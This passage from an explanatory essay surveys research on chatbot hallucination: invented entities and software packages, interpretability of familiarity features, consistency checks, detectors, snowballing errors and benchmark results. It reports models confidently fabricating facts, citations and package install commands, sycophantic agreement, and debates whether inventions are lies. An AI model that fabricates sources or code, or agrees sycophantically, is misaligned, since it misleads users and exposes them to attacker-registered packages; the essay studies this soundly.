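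To settle the question, a researcher could sort real items by how often they appear in a known training corpus, from one mention to several hundred, and add invented items with zero mentions that human raters find equally plausible and specific. In Jung and Gonen's own check, raters found invented entities less specific than rare real ones. The researcher would then ask the same models the same questions about every item, including whether it exists, and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. If Fan and colleagues are right, wrong answers should be most common at some low number of mentions and less common at zero. If models respond to obscure and nonexistent things in the same way, the rate of wrong answers should hardly change between zero mentions and a few. OLMo would be a good model to start with because its training corpus is public, but the test would also have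 to include a current frontier model.

### Software that nobody published

Programmers, like travellers, can ask for things that don't exist. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that no one could properly fulfil as stated and gave them to 17 models with downloadable weights and 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. Some requests named plausible-sounding software that didn't exist. Others asked for something mathematically impossible, such as an exact count of the different items in an endless stream using a fixed amount of memory. The rest included requests with misspelled names of real packages.

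In 54% of cases, the models responded with code or claims that had no basis, and in 31% they refused. In most of the remaining replies, they found a sound way to help, such as by correcting a misspelling. The models refused selectively, since on 91 similar requests that could be fulfilled, they wrongly refused only once in 1,547 replies.

Larger models were much better at recognizing theoretical impossibilities than plausible software that doesn't exist. On the impossibilities, the hallucination rate fell from 84% for models of up to 7 billion parameters to 32% for those of 80 billion or more. On the nonexistent software, it fell only from 88% to 61%. For invented packages for the programming languages JavaScript and Rust, even the large models hallucinated 85% of the time. The smaller models ran in a compressed form that might have hurt their performance, so size may not explain all of the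 improvement.

The likely reason is the same as for President Cain and the boron pastry: textbooks explain why certain algorithms can't exist, but nobody writes articles saying that a particular package was never published. A visible flaw in the name does help the models, which accepted a misspelled package name 14% of the time and a correctly spelled, invented JavaScript package 94% of the time.

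One request asked for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", an invented JavaScript package, and 16 of the 17 models answered as if it existed. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest of them, supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. The command is itself a security risk, because attackers can register package names that models tend to invent, and a programmer who runs the command would then install the attacker's code.

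In 19% of the hallucinated replies, the model warned that the software might not exist or that the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. Dasu and colleagues infer that many failures don't come from gaps in knowledge, and they propose asking whether a request is feasible before asking for the code.

### Rewording the question

A user can do the same with any topic by asking about the assumption first. Instead of "What is the history of the linoleum harvest meme?", the user can ask "Is there a meme called the linoleum harvest?" and ask for the history only if the answer is yes. It makes sense to do this in a new conversation, where no earlier reply has treated the meme as real. A shorter method is to allow for a denial in the question itself, as in "When, if ever, did Little Tarrow crown an Eel King?"

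The best evidence for asking whether a thing exists before asking about it comes from PhantomBench, where Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted far fewer invented terms when asked whether they existed. But Jung and Gonen asked their questions separately, so they didn't measure how a model answers a second question after denying that the thing exists. The method also works less well for some models. Gemma 3 12B claimed that 47.5% of invented entities were real even when asked directly, and Llama 3.1 8B would have done better with a plain question about the date.

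Dasu and colleagues offer less direct evidence. They worded some requests as routine work ("For our internal docs, write...") and others as questions from someone curious or learning. Models hallucinated on 64% of requests for internal documentation and about 43% of the questions. But each task appeared with only one wording, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. A question like "How do I use this package?" also assumes that the package exists, so the result may have more to do with tone than with assumptions.

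In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) kept the content the same while changing the wording. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 debatable claims as either questions or statements, some with added phrases like "I am convinced". Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy (excessive agreement, flattery and similar behaviour), while replies to statements showed much more, especially when the user sounded certain. Having a model turn the statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. This is good evidence that wording alone can change a reply, but the topics were matters of opinion, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. A model may be more willing to disagree with an opinion than to doubt that something the user mentions, such as a festival, exists.

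Asking a chatbot whether a question is sound seems to help little. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tried this with real questions from Reddit, half of which contained a false assumption. Qwen2.5-7B gave the sound questions an average score of 0.93 and the flawed ones 0.84, so it rated both kinds highly. A user will probably do better to ask about the doubtful assumption directly.

With that approach, models make the opposite mistake and reject many true assumptions. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, had models judge individual assumptions taken from questions. On a set built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 92% of the false assumptions without looking anything up, but also rejected 26% of the true ones. On questions about cancer, it rejected 67% of the true ones. Methods that made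 models check every question for false assumptions therefore made their answers worse overall once the researchers accounted for how rare such assumptions are. They found a false assumption in about 13 of 100 real questions to chatbots.

If each of those 100 questions rested on one assumption, and a model judged the assumptions as accurately as Gemini 3 Flash judged the Wikidata set, it would reject 12 of the 13 false assumptions and 23 of the 87 true ones. Only about a third of its rejections would be right. If half the assumptions were false, nearly four in five would be. Asking a chatbot whether something exists is therefore most useful to someone who already has a reason to doubt it, for example because no shop seems to stock the book they want. If a friend says they went to an obscure village fair last year, a chatbot's "no" is weak evidence that the fair doesn't exist.

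## Whether the model can tell that it is inventing

A chatbot's answer to "Does this fair exist?" is generated text like any other. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also look at the numbers it computes before it writes. These numbers usually differ between names the model can recall facts about and names it can't. This difference leads some models to decline to answer, while others invent an answer anyway. The difference is a better guide to whether a name is familiar than to whether an answer is true.

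### Features for known and unknown names

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and after each layer the token has a hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched the hidden states of Google's Gemma 2 models for a sign that the model could recall facts about a name. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

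To interpret the hidden states, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each state as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. For each feature, they took the share of known names that activated it and subtracted the share of unknown names that did. One feature responded mostly to known names of all four kinds and another mostly to unknown ones. The second was active on "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

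A feature can track familiarity without affecting the answer, so Ferrando and colleagues also turned the features up. They replaced the model's hidden state x with x + αd, where d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. Turning up the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma 2 model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it normally declined to answer about. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

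The unknown-name feature also interferes with recall. Later parts of the model normally carry facts from the name to the place where the answer begins, and they drew less on the name when this feature was high. The autoencoders came from the base model, before any training to refuse, so post-training seems to have repurposed an existing signal.

### How a half-familiar name gets an answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how similar features connect in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, and it completed it with "pickleball". When they asked about Batkin in the chat format, it apologized and said it had no record of such an athlete.

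Lindsey and colleagues describe a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default in the chat format and push the model toward an apology. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model replies "Basketball" when asked his sport.

Turning up the "known answer" features for Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Turning them down for Jordan sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified". But turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also report that their method gives a satisfying explanation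 for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

The same circuit can explain an invented answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and co-author of the study, it declined. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy but not for Batson. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, the model declined the Karpathy question too. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the refusal, although the model had no correct title to give.

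The same thing could happen with Little Tarrow. If its name appeared in many bus timetables but its fair appeared nowhere, a chatbot might treat the village as familiar and then make up a plausible year for the fair. This would also explain Fan and colleagues' finding that models invented more about obscure artworks and papers than about made-up ones. The explanation is still a hypothesis, because the tracing covered only one model and a few hand-picked prompts.

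Current models often treat a name that nearly matches a famous person's as that person's name. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 did this with near-miss versions of public figures' names 66% of the time, GPT-5.6 Luna 79% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 95%. The three models claimed to know wholly synthetic names only 5%, 15% and 20% of the time. Treating a near miss as a typing error is often sensible, since someone who types "Michael Joordan" almost certainly means Michael Jordan. But if the name belongs to an obscure person, the chatbot may give that person a celebrity's biography.

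When a name is wholly invented, the model may have nothing to base its answer on. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) translated the internal states of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, into words. The states for real people contained associations such as alternating current for Tesla and radioactivity for Curie. Those for invented people such as Halvard Kessler contained only fragments of names, yet the model still completed sentences about them with confident answers.

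### A signal that goes unused

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four versions of Bielik, a Polish language model, on famous, obscure and invented names. Simple measures of how concentrated the model's activity was, taken before the answer began, separated famous names from invented ones with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00. The AUC is the chance that a measure correctly tells which is which in a random pair of one famous and one invented name, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

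The models hardly ever acted on this signal. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of whom were obscure or invented, they refused twice and hedged once. A strong familiarity signal also didn't mean that they had their facts right. The smallest model separated famous from invented names almost perfectly, but under a strict standard it gave a fully correct answer for none of 42 famous athletes. The largest model gave one for 19 of them. Models often identified an athlete correctly and then added invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

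A follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), covered twelve models from four families. In the largest model of each family, a simple classifier using the hidden states separated real from invented Polish names with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93. Spelling accounted for some of this, because a program given only the letters of the names reached 0.79. Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM never refused in 1,600 answers each. Gemma 4 refused in 52% to 64% of answers about real people but only 3% of those about cities, so its refusals depended on the kind of question as well as on familiarity.

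Brzezinka then edited Gemma 4's hidden states the way Ferrando and colleagues had. Making famous athletes look unfamiliar to the model raised the refusal rate from 24% to 100%. Making obscure and invented athletes look familiar cut it from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them. Random edits of the same size never produced a refusal and often turned the output into nonsense. Brzezinka tested only 42 athletes in each group and derived the edits from those same athletes, so the effect may be smaller on new names. The test still shows that a model can have a usable signal of familiarity, and that whether the signal leads to a refusal depends on training. Nobody has yet shown that a similar edit can make Bielik refuse.

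### Wrong answers with the right one inside

Sometimes a model gives a wrong answer although researchers can find the right one in its internal states. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, put 500 factual questions to each of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a failure when the first token of the right answer didn't have the highest score at the point where the answer begins. In symbols, the margin is

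M = z_answer − z_rival

where z is the score a token gets from the final layer and the rival is the strongest competing token. A negative margin means that the model starts writing something else.

For each failure, the researchers tried to read the right answer from the model's middle layers. They counted it as readable if its first token scored higher there than those of up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same kind. For a birthplace, the right city had to beat other people's birthplaces. The right answer was readable in 23% to 43% of failures, depending on the model and the reading method. A control reader trained on random labels got 10% to 15%, about the same as guessing among nine candidates. The three methods often disagreed about which failures were readable, and all three agreed on only 10% to 16%.

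The wording of the prompt affects whether a model outputs an answer it has stored. Ruscio and Thompson found pairs of prompts that asked the same question in different formats, where one prompt produced the correct answer and the other did not. Copying a late internal state from the successful run into the failing one corrected the first token in 56% to 89% of cases. Copying a state from a run on a different question corrected it in at most 12%.

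Ruscio and Thompson also raised the support for the right answer to the level typical of questions the model answers correctly. This corrected the first token in 83% to 92% of failures, but the complete answer was right in only 31% to 38%, since a token such as "San" can begin the names of many cities. The method can't correct errors in practice because someone must already know the right answer. Failures in which the right answer was readable were no easier to correct than the others, so it is wrong to say that the model almost gave the right answer in those cases. Ruscio and Thompson warn against treating a readable answer as something the model believes.

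Other researchers have found a similar gap by giving hints. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), a model that should have produced "unilateralism" answered "isolationism". It got the right answer in 20 of 20 attempts when told that the word began with "u", and in none without the hint. People in this situation often report that a word is on the tip of their tongue. The model had the option to report this too, but it answered "isolationism" again. A separate paper with the same main title as Ruscio and Thompson's, *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), found that a model's uncertainty at the first token of an answer predicts an error nearly as well as its average uncertainty over the whole answer.

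These studies concern real facts. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that a model makes however the question is worded from "semantic illusions", in which the model can answer an equivalent question correctly. The trick question about Moses and the Ark can produce a semantic illusion. An answer about the first Eel King of Little Tarrow can't be a failure to retrieve the right name, because there is no right name. At most, the model could contain a signal that the Eel King is unfamiliar.

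### Asking three times who wrote the paper

Users can't see a model's hidden states, but they can ask it the same question again. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, had models suggest 1,000 computer science titles each and used exact-match web searches to sort the real from the invented. They then asked the same model three times, in separate sessions, who wrote each work, and had it estimate how much the lists of authors overlapped. The idea comes from detectives, who question witnesses separately and compare their stories. A model that has learned a paper's authors should name them every time, whereas invented authors should vary.

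Agrawal and colleagues compared the author test with asking the model ten times whether the work existed and counting the share of "yes" replies. For GPT-4, the author test had an AUC of 0.878 and the best version of the direct question had 0.887. The author test worked better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Combining the two methods worked best for every model, but neither method worked well with the smallest Llama 2.

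The author test fails when an invented title resembles a real one. GPT-4 made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and all three times named its authors as Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The test can also reject a real paper whose authors the model never learned. A reference may therefore be fake even when the answers agree, though disagreement is still a good reason to doubt it. Each answer has to come from a new conversation, because a chatbot that can see its first list of authors may repeat it.

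Brzezinka's later results suggest that consistency and familiarity detect different errors. Variation in meaning across five answers was a poor way to tell real names from invented ones (AUCs from 0.48 to 0.75), but it predicted wrong answers about real people and places more reliably (AUCs from 0.76 to 0.81).

### Detectors that read along

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built a detector that flags invented names, dates and citations while the model is writing. For each token it computes

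p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the token's hidden state, w and b are learned numbers, and σ turns the result into a probability. To train it, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label the names and dates in thousands of answers as supported or not. The labels were imperfect: in a test with planted errors, Claude caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the simple detector had an AUC of 0.87. A version that also made small adjustments to the model reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a consistency measure. When its threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 10% of genuine items, the better version caught about 72% of the invented ones. If an answer contained 100 names and dates, 10 of them invented, this version would flag about 7 of the invented items and 9 of the 90 genuine ones, so more than half of its warnings would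 be false.

Obeso and colleagues also used the detector to stop an answer and replace it with "I don't know". On SimpleQA, this made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing errors by a worthwhile amount also removed about half of the correct answers. They consider the detector too unreliable for practical use. It is also less suited to catching false claims that link real things, such as crediting a real author with someone else's book.

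| Method | What it separates | Models tested | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking three times who wrote a work (Agrawal and colleagues) | Real and invented titles | GPT-4, 2023 | 0.88 |
| Asking ten times whether it exists (Agrawal and colleagues) | Real and invented titles | GPT-4, 2023 | 0.89 |
| Hidden states before the answer (Brzezinka) | Real and invented Polish names | Four models with 11 to 14 billion parameters, 2026 | 0.86–0.93 |
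| Agreement among five answers (Brzezinka) | Right and wrong answers about real names | The same four models | 0.76–0.81 |
| Hidden states during the answer (Obeso and colleagues) | Supported and invented names, dates and citations | Llama 3.3 70B, 2025 | 0.90 |

The tests used different material, so the AUCs are only roughly comparable.

A detector trained on one model also worked when that model read text written by another, though its AUC usually fell by 0.02 to 0.04. The detector probably responds to claims that are unfamiliar or implausible to the reading model, whoever wrote them. It can't have been picking up the reading model's hidden awareness of its own deceit, because that model had not invented anything.

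### Bullshit, guesses, roles and lies

*ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), by the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, uses "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter can ignore it. Hicks and colleagues argue that a language model's purpose is to produce text that looks human, so it produces both true and false statements without concern for the truth. They call this "soft" bullshit, which requires no intention to deceive, whereas "hard" bullshit is meant to mislead people about what the speaker is doing.

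Bielik fits this description well, since its answers were just as assertive when its internal states marked a name as unfamiliar. Haiku and Gemma fit it less well, because familiarity affects whether they answer at all. Hicks and colleagues could reply that familiarity isn't truth. A hoax repeated on thousands of websites would presumably be familiar too, and in the Karpathy case familiarity led to a false answer. That reply seems right about truth, but "indifference" leaves out familiarity's effect on whether a model answers, which is the part of the process that post-training has changed most.

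Scott Alexander's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026) compares chatbots to students taking an exam. A student who hasn't studied may guess on a multiple-choice question, but would be ashamed to make up an essay with false sources about who invented the cotton gin. A model has no such shame, and training has rewarded even its wildest guesses when they happened to be right. Alexander therefore asks why models sometimes don't hallucinate, and he credits post-training.

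Haiku's behaviour supports this account. Without the chat format it guessed a sport for Batkin, and in the chat format it took a trained refusal to stop the guess. The invented authors also varied, which looks like guessing. But a student who guesses usually knows it, whereas the Karpathy case suggests that a model can fail to detect that it lacks the answer. Ruscio and Thompson's results also complicate Alexander's claim that a model gives its real best guess, because a better answer can sometimes be read from inside the model.

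In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds describe a chatbot as a model playing a character. A helpful expert in a dialogue normally has an answer, so the model writes one. This explains why the same weights produced pickleball in one format and an apology in the other, and it fits Shane's account of Bing as an actor playing a search engine. The idea's weakness is that it fits almost any reply. An expert character might answer the question about Batson or admit ignorance, and only the familiarity signal helps predict which. Role-play is also compatible with guessing, because the model may have to guess a name or date that the character's lines need.

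By the usual definition, a liar asserts something they believe to be false, generally in order to deceive. The best evidence that inventions are lies is that a model can give a wrong answer when the right one can be read from its internal states, or write a biography when those states mark the name as unfamiliar. Alexander originally planned to call the essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations", and reports that features related to deception are active while models hallucinate. Friends talked him out of the title, arguing that the model has no better answer to hide.

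None of the experiments above tested for deception features, and their results mostly count against lying. Haiku seems to have named the wrong paper because its signal for a known answer was on when it should have been off, which is closer to an honest mistake. In Bielik the signal was right but had almost no effect on the answer. To call an invention a lie, researchers would have to show that the model represented the statement as false and that this representation helped to produce it. Being able to read the right answer inside the model doesn't meet that standard, and a made-up meme has no right answer to conceal. A chatbot that explains such a meme might still be pretending to know something, but showing this would also require evidence that its ignorance played a part in the reply.

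### Why an apology proves little

ChatGPT's apology to Davis for the AAAS study was also generated text, as a commenter pointed out at the time. The apology might have drawn on the model's earlier internal states, which remain available during a conversation, but we can't tell from its wording whether it did.

Asking a model directly what it knows has not been reliable either. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 "Are you sure you know" followed by a name it didn't know, it was more likely to answer "yes" than "no". Turning up the known-name feature made "yes" even more likely, so the answer was somewhat connected to the internal signal, but too weakly to be correct.

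A better test would challenge true and false answers in the same words. Apologies would be useful for detecting invented answers if the chatbot apologized much more often for false answers than for true ones, but not if it apologized equally often for both. Even a large difference wouldn't show that the model had detected the error when it first wrote the answer. To test that, researchers would have to compare the apologies with the model's hidden states from when it wrote the answer.

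## How long, open-ended answers multiply inventions

A chatbot can answer whether a village fair exists with one claim, but it needs dozens to give the fair's history. If an answer contains 20 claims, each with an independent 5% chance of being false, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. About 64% of such answers would therefore contain at least one false claim.

In tests, too, the share of answers containing an error is higher than the share of claims that are wrong. According to Aigazine, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 reports that, with reasoning, the model got 0.8% of its claims wrong, while 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. For the equivalent version of GPT-5, the figures were 1.1% and 7.3%. If errors were independent, a 0.8% error rate would produce errors in 5.8% of responses when each response made seven or eight claims. Real responses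 probably contain more claims than that, which suggests that errors cluster in certain responses, though some wrong claims may also have been too minor to count as major errors.

### How one invention calls for others

Errors can cluster because a model continues from what it has already written. Suppose a chatbot falsely writes that the Little Tarrow fair ends with the crowning of an Eel King. That sentence becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next token. Descriptions of a custom often say who started it and when, so the chatbot is likely to add a founder and a year, and unlikely to say that there is no such custom. If the user asks for a source, the chatbot also has to supply an author and a title.

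Suppose the first false claim in an answer raises the chance of error in each later claim from 5% to 20%. The share of 20-claim answers with at least one false claim would still be 64%, because the error rate doesn't change until after the first error. But the average number of false claims per answer would rise from 1 to about 2.1. A reader who finds one invention therefore has good reason to distrust the rest of the answer.

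Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested whether models support a wrong answer with claims they would otherwise reject. They put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to GPT-4 and to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. A third asked whether a number was prime, a third whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and a third whether a list of flights connected two cities.

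Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. These questions take several steps to work out, which a model can't do while producing a single token, so the first word was often wrong. The models then wrote explanations to support the wrong answer. GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. It also wrote that John P. Hale, a senator from New Hampshire, had attended the University of Pennsylvania, but when asked separately about Hale's education, it gave Bowdoin College.

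When the researchers presented such false claims on their own, ChatGPT recognized 67% of them as false and GPT-4 recognized 87%. These figures may somewhat overstate the models' ability to spot errors, since a model that tends to answer "no" would also do well at rejecting false claims. Still, the examples show that a model can write something false even when it has the relevant fact.

When told to think step by step, the models got every senator question right, and their error rates fell to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. But when GPT-4 still got a question wrong, its reasoning nearly always contained a false claim that it could recognize as false when asked about it separately. Raising the temperature made little difference.

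These results are now mainly of historical interest because many newer models write out their reasoning before answering. Zhang and colleagues expected the same effect in open-ended writing, where nobody can predict which sentence will contain the first mistake, but they didn't test it. Their method of detecting the effect would also work poorly on niche topics, because a model can do the arithmetic needed to reject 13 as a factor but has no information about Little Tarrow that would let it reject the Eel King's founder.

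### Three questions in a row

The HalluHard benchmark tests long answers on topics where models have much less information to draw on. Besides the short questions on niche and fabricated items, Fan and colleagues prepared 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. A second language model read each of the first two replies and wrote a natural follow-up question, so each conversation had three turns. The test relied on instructing models to support factual claims with citations in the text, except in programming, where citations are rarer.

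An automated judge then extracted individual claims, searched for the cited works and read them in full, including PDFs. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the reference was wrong or the source didn't fully support the claim. For example, one model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper exists, but it requires answers that do not change over time, so the claim counted as a hallucination.

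To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the 250 opening questions in each of the first three fields and checked up to five claims per reply. In programming they used all 200 conversations but judged each reply as a whole, because a function that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in the code. The table shows the percentage of claims, or of replies in programming, that contained a hallucination. Both models date from late 2025, and GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning on.

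| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming (replies) | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

The averages mix two measures. Outside programming, Opus 4.5 failed on about 71% of claims without web search and 31% with it, a larger improvement than in the overall average. But with search, Opus did slightly worse in programming and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse in law.

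Opus's 84% failure rate on research can include true statements, because a statement fails if its citation has the wrong details or the source supports only part of it. This standard is severe but appropriate for testing whether readers can rely on the citations. The judge's decisions matched those of human annotators on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content decisions, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of content decisions. This check covered only ten replies, all about research.

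Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models could get their hallucination rate down to around 1% on LongFact, an older test of long answers on well-documented topics, even without web access. On HalluHard, GPT-5 with reasoning had a rate of 64.8%. Some of that gap comes from HalluHard's demand for exact citations and some from its more obscure material, but the two rates don't show how much each contributes. Rates also depend on the model. In an OpenAI chart that covers LongFact and another test of long answers, the rates without browsing run from 0.8% to 37.7%.

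More capable models in the same family generally hallucinated less. Without reasoning, the average hallucination rate fell from 71.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) to 58.8% for GPT-5.2 (December 2025). Late-2026 models may well do better again, so the 2025 rates are a poor guide to what a user would get now.

A rate per claim can also hide the effect of length. With more reasoning effort, the models tended to write longer answers with more references. On the legal questions, Opus 4.5's hallucination rate was 46.2% at low effort and 44.8% at high effort, but the number of claims the judge extracted rose from 1,184 to 1,454. The rate therefore fell slightly while the number of hallucinated claims rose by about a fifth, from about 547 to 651. GPT-5.2 improved on both measures, and its hallucinated claims fell from about 588 without reasoning to 380 at high effort.

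### The right paper with the wrong contents

Half of the research questions came from little-cited papers, with 5 to 30 citations, and half from papers with more than 1,000. For these questions, Fan and colleagues also counted wrong references separately from unsupported content. A claim with a nonexistent source usually fails on content too, so subtracting reference failures from all failures gives the share of claims that cited a real work correctly but went beyond it or contradicted it.

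| Model | Wrong reference | Unsupported content | Correct reference but unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | about 45% |
| Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | about 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 73.8% | about 47% |
| GPT-5.2 with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | about 46% |

The first column probably overstates outright invention, because a real paper cited with the wrong year can also fail the reference check. Web search cut reference failures to 7% or less for both models, but for GPT-5.2 the share of claims in the last column hardly changed. Search mostly replaced bad references with good ones, and many of the claims attached to the good ones still failed. Among claims with a correct reference, GPT-5.2's rate of content failures fell from about 66% to 49%. Opus improved far more, from about 74% to 24%.

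The remaining failures probably occur because a paper's title is much easier to find than its contents. Titles appear in bibliographies and indexes across the web, while a detail of the method may appear only in the full text. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from the links they found. Fan and colleagues also observed that Claude cited more encyclopedic sources and GPT more research papers. Part of Opus's lead may therefore come from choosing sources it could read.

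### Mistakes that come back in later turns

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, since each reply has the whole conversation as input. In the research conversations, between 3.7% and 20.5% of the wrong references from the first turn appeared again later, depending on the model. DeepSeek's reasoning model repeated 16 of 433, Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256, and GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166.

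The repeated references show that errors carry over, but they can't explain the whole rise, because most of the wrong references never came back. An early mistake could also lead to later ones without a repeated citation, for instance if a model develops an unsupported claim. The follow-up questions may also have been harder. In law, the second model had instructions to make them specific, and a more specific question is likely to need a rarer fact. Researchers could separate these causes by correcting the mistakes in the first reply and then asking the same follow-up questions. If the rate still rose, the questions would be at least partly responsible.

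Microsoft's Bing chatbot had a cruder version of the problem in February 2023. Willison (2023), in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing*, recounts that Microsoft limited the chatbot to five messages per conversation after it had behaved strangely in public. Mikhail Parakhin, a senior Microsoft executive involved in Bing, told Willison that after many turns of rude or odd statements, the model could mix up who had said what and begin predicting the user's next line instead of replying.

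The limit dealt with strange behaviour rather than wrong facts, but starting again also removes any invented references from the model's input. A user who finds an invention in an answer can do the same by opening a new conversation. That is probably better than arguing with the chatbot, since arguing with Bing led it to produce a newsletter and an excerpt to support a post that didn't exist.

### Why programming went the other way

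In programming, hallucinations became less common over the three turns. The judge looked for packages, functions and settings that don't exist, such as "read_jsonl", which sounds like a function in the Python library pandas but isn't one. Fan and colleagues attribute the fall to the conversations narrowing from broad requests to build something to fixing one function or handling one unusual case, which left less room for plausible but wrong code. This fits PhantomBench's finding that loosely constrained questions lead to more inventions.

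The marking method may also have contributed. One invented function failed a whole reply, so shorter replies had fewer chances to fail. If each function call independently had a 2% chance of being invented, a reply with 30 calls would fail about 45% of the time and a reply with 5 calls about 10% of the time. Shortening replies would therefore cut the failure rate steeply even if the model were no better at each call. Either way, a programmer who asks for one small piece at a time should find fewer inventions in each reply, though not necessarily fewer in the finished program.

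Failures were also more common on obscure topics. GPT-5 without reasoning failed in 28.7% of its replies about Python, one of the most widely used programming languages, and in 62.0% of its replies about Elixir, which is much less common.

### Would a chatbot that never invented be dull?

If long, loosely defined requests lead chatbots to invent things, a developer could train a chatbot to write short answers and claim little. Parakhin thought this would ruin it. In a remark that Willison quotes, he equated hallucinations with creativity and wrote, "You can clamp down on hallucinations—and it is super-boring." He said the chatbot would then answer "I don't know" all the time or just read out search results, which are also sometimes wrong. He thought Bing needed to sound less confident when it was unsure.

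Willison's test of Bing suggests the remark is half right. Asked who would win a debate on AI ethics between Willison and the blogger Andy Baio, Bing summarized their shared work and suggested that they might agree more than disagree. The answer impressed Willison, but it also credited the two with raising a question about human dignity that he didn't think either had ever raised. The playful conclusion needed some imagination, but it would have been just as good without the false attribution.

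There is a mathematical version of Parakhin's worry. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, treat the truth as a set K of valid statements. A model Gₙ trains on a sample S of n statements from K, and supp(Gₙ) is the set of everything it could then output. They ask for two things as n grows:

- consistency: Pr[supp(Gₙ) ⊄ K \ S] → 0
- breadth: Pr[supp(Gₙ) ⊇ K \ S] → 1

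K \ S is the set of valid statements that were not in the training sample. A consistent model eventually outputs only statements from this set, and a model with breadth can eventually output all of them. The paper proves that for most collections of possible languages, no model in a large class that includes next-token predictors can have both consistency and breadth.

To see the difficulty, imagine an endless list of plausible statements in which either all are true or exactly one is false. The training text contains only true statements, and however long it gets, some statements on the list will be missing. Any missing statement could be false or merely rare, so adding more true examples can't show whether the list contains a falsehood. A model that can write everything on the list will include the falsehood if there is one. A model that always leaves out some missing statement as a precaution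 never achieves breadth when all the statements are true.

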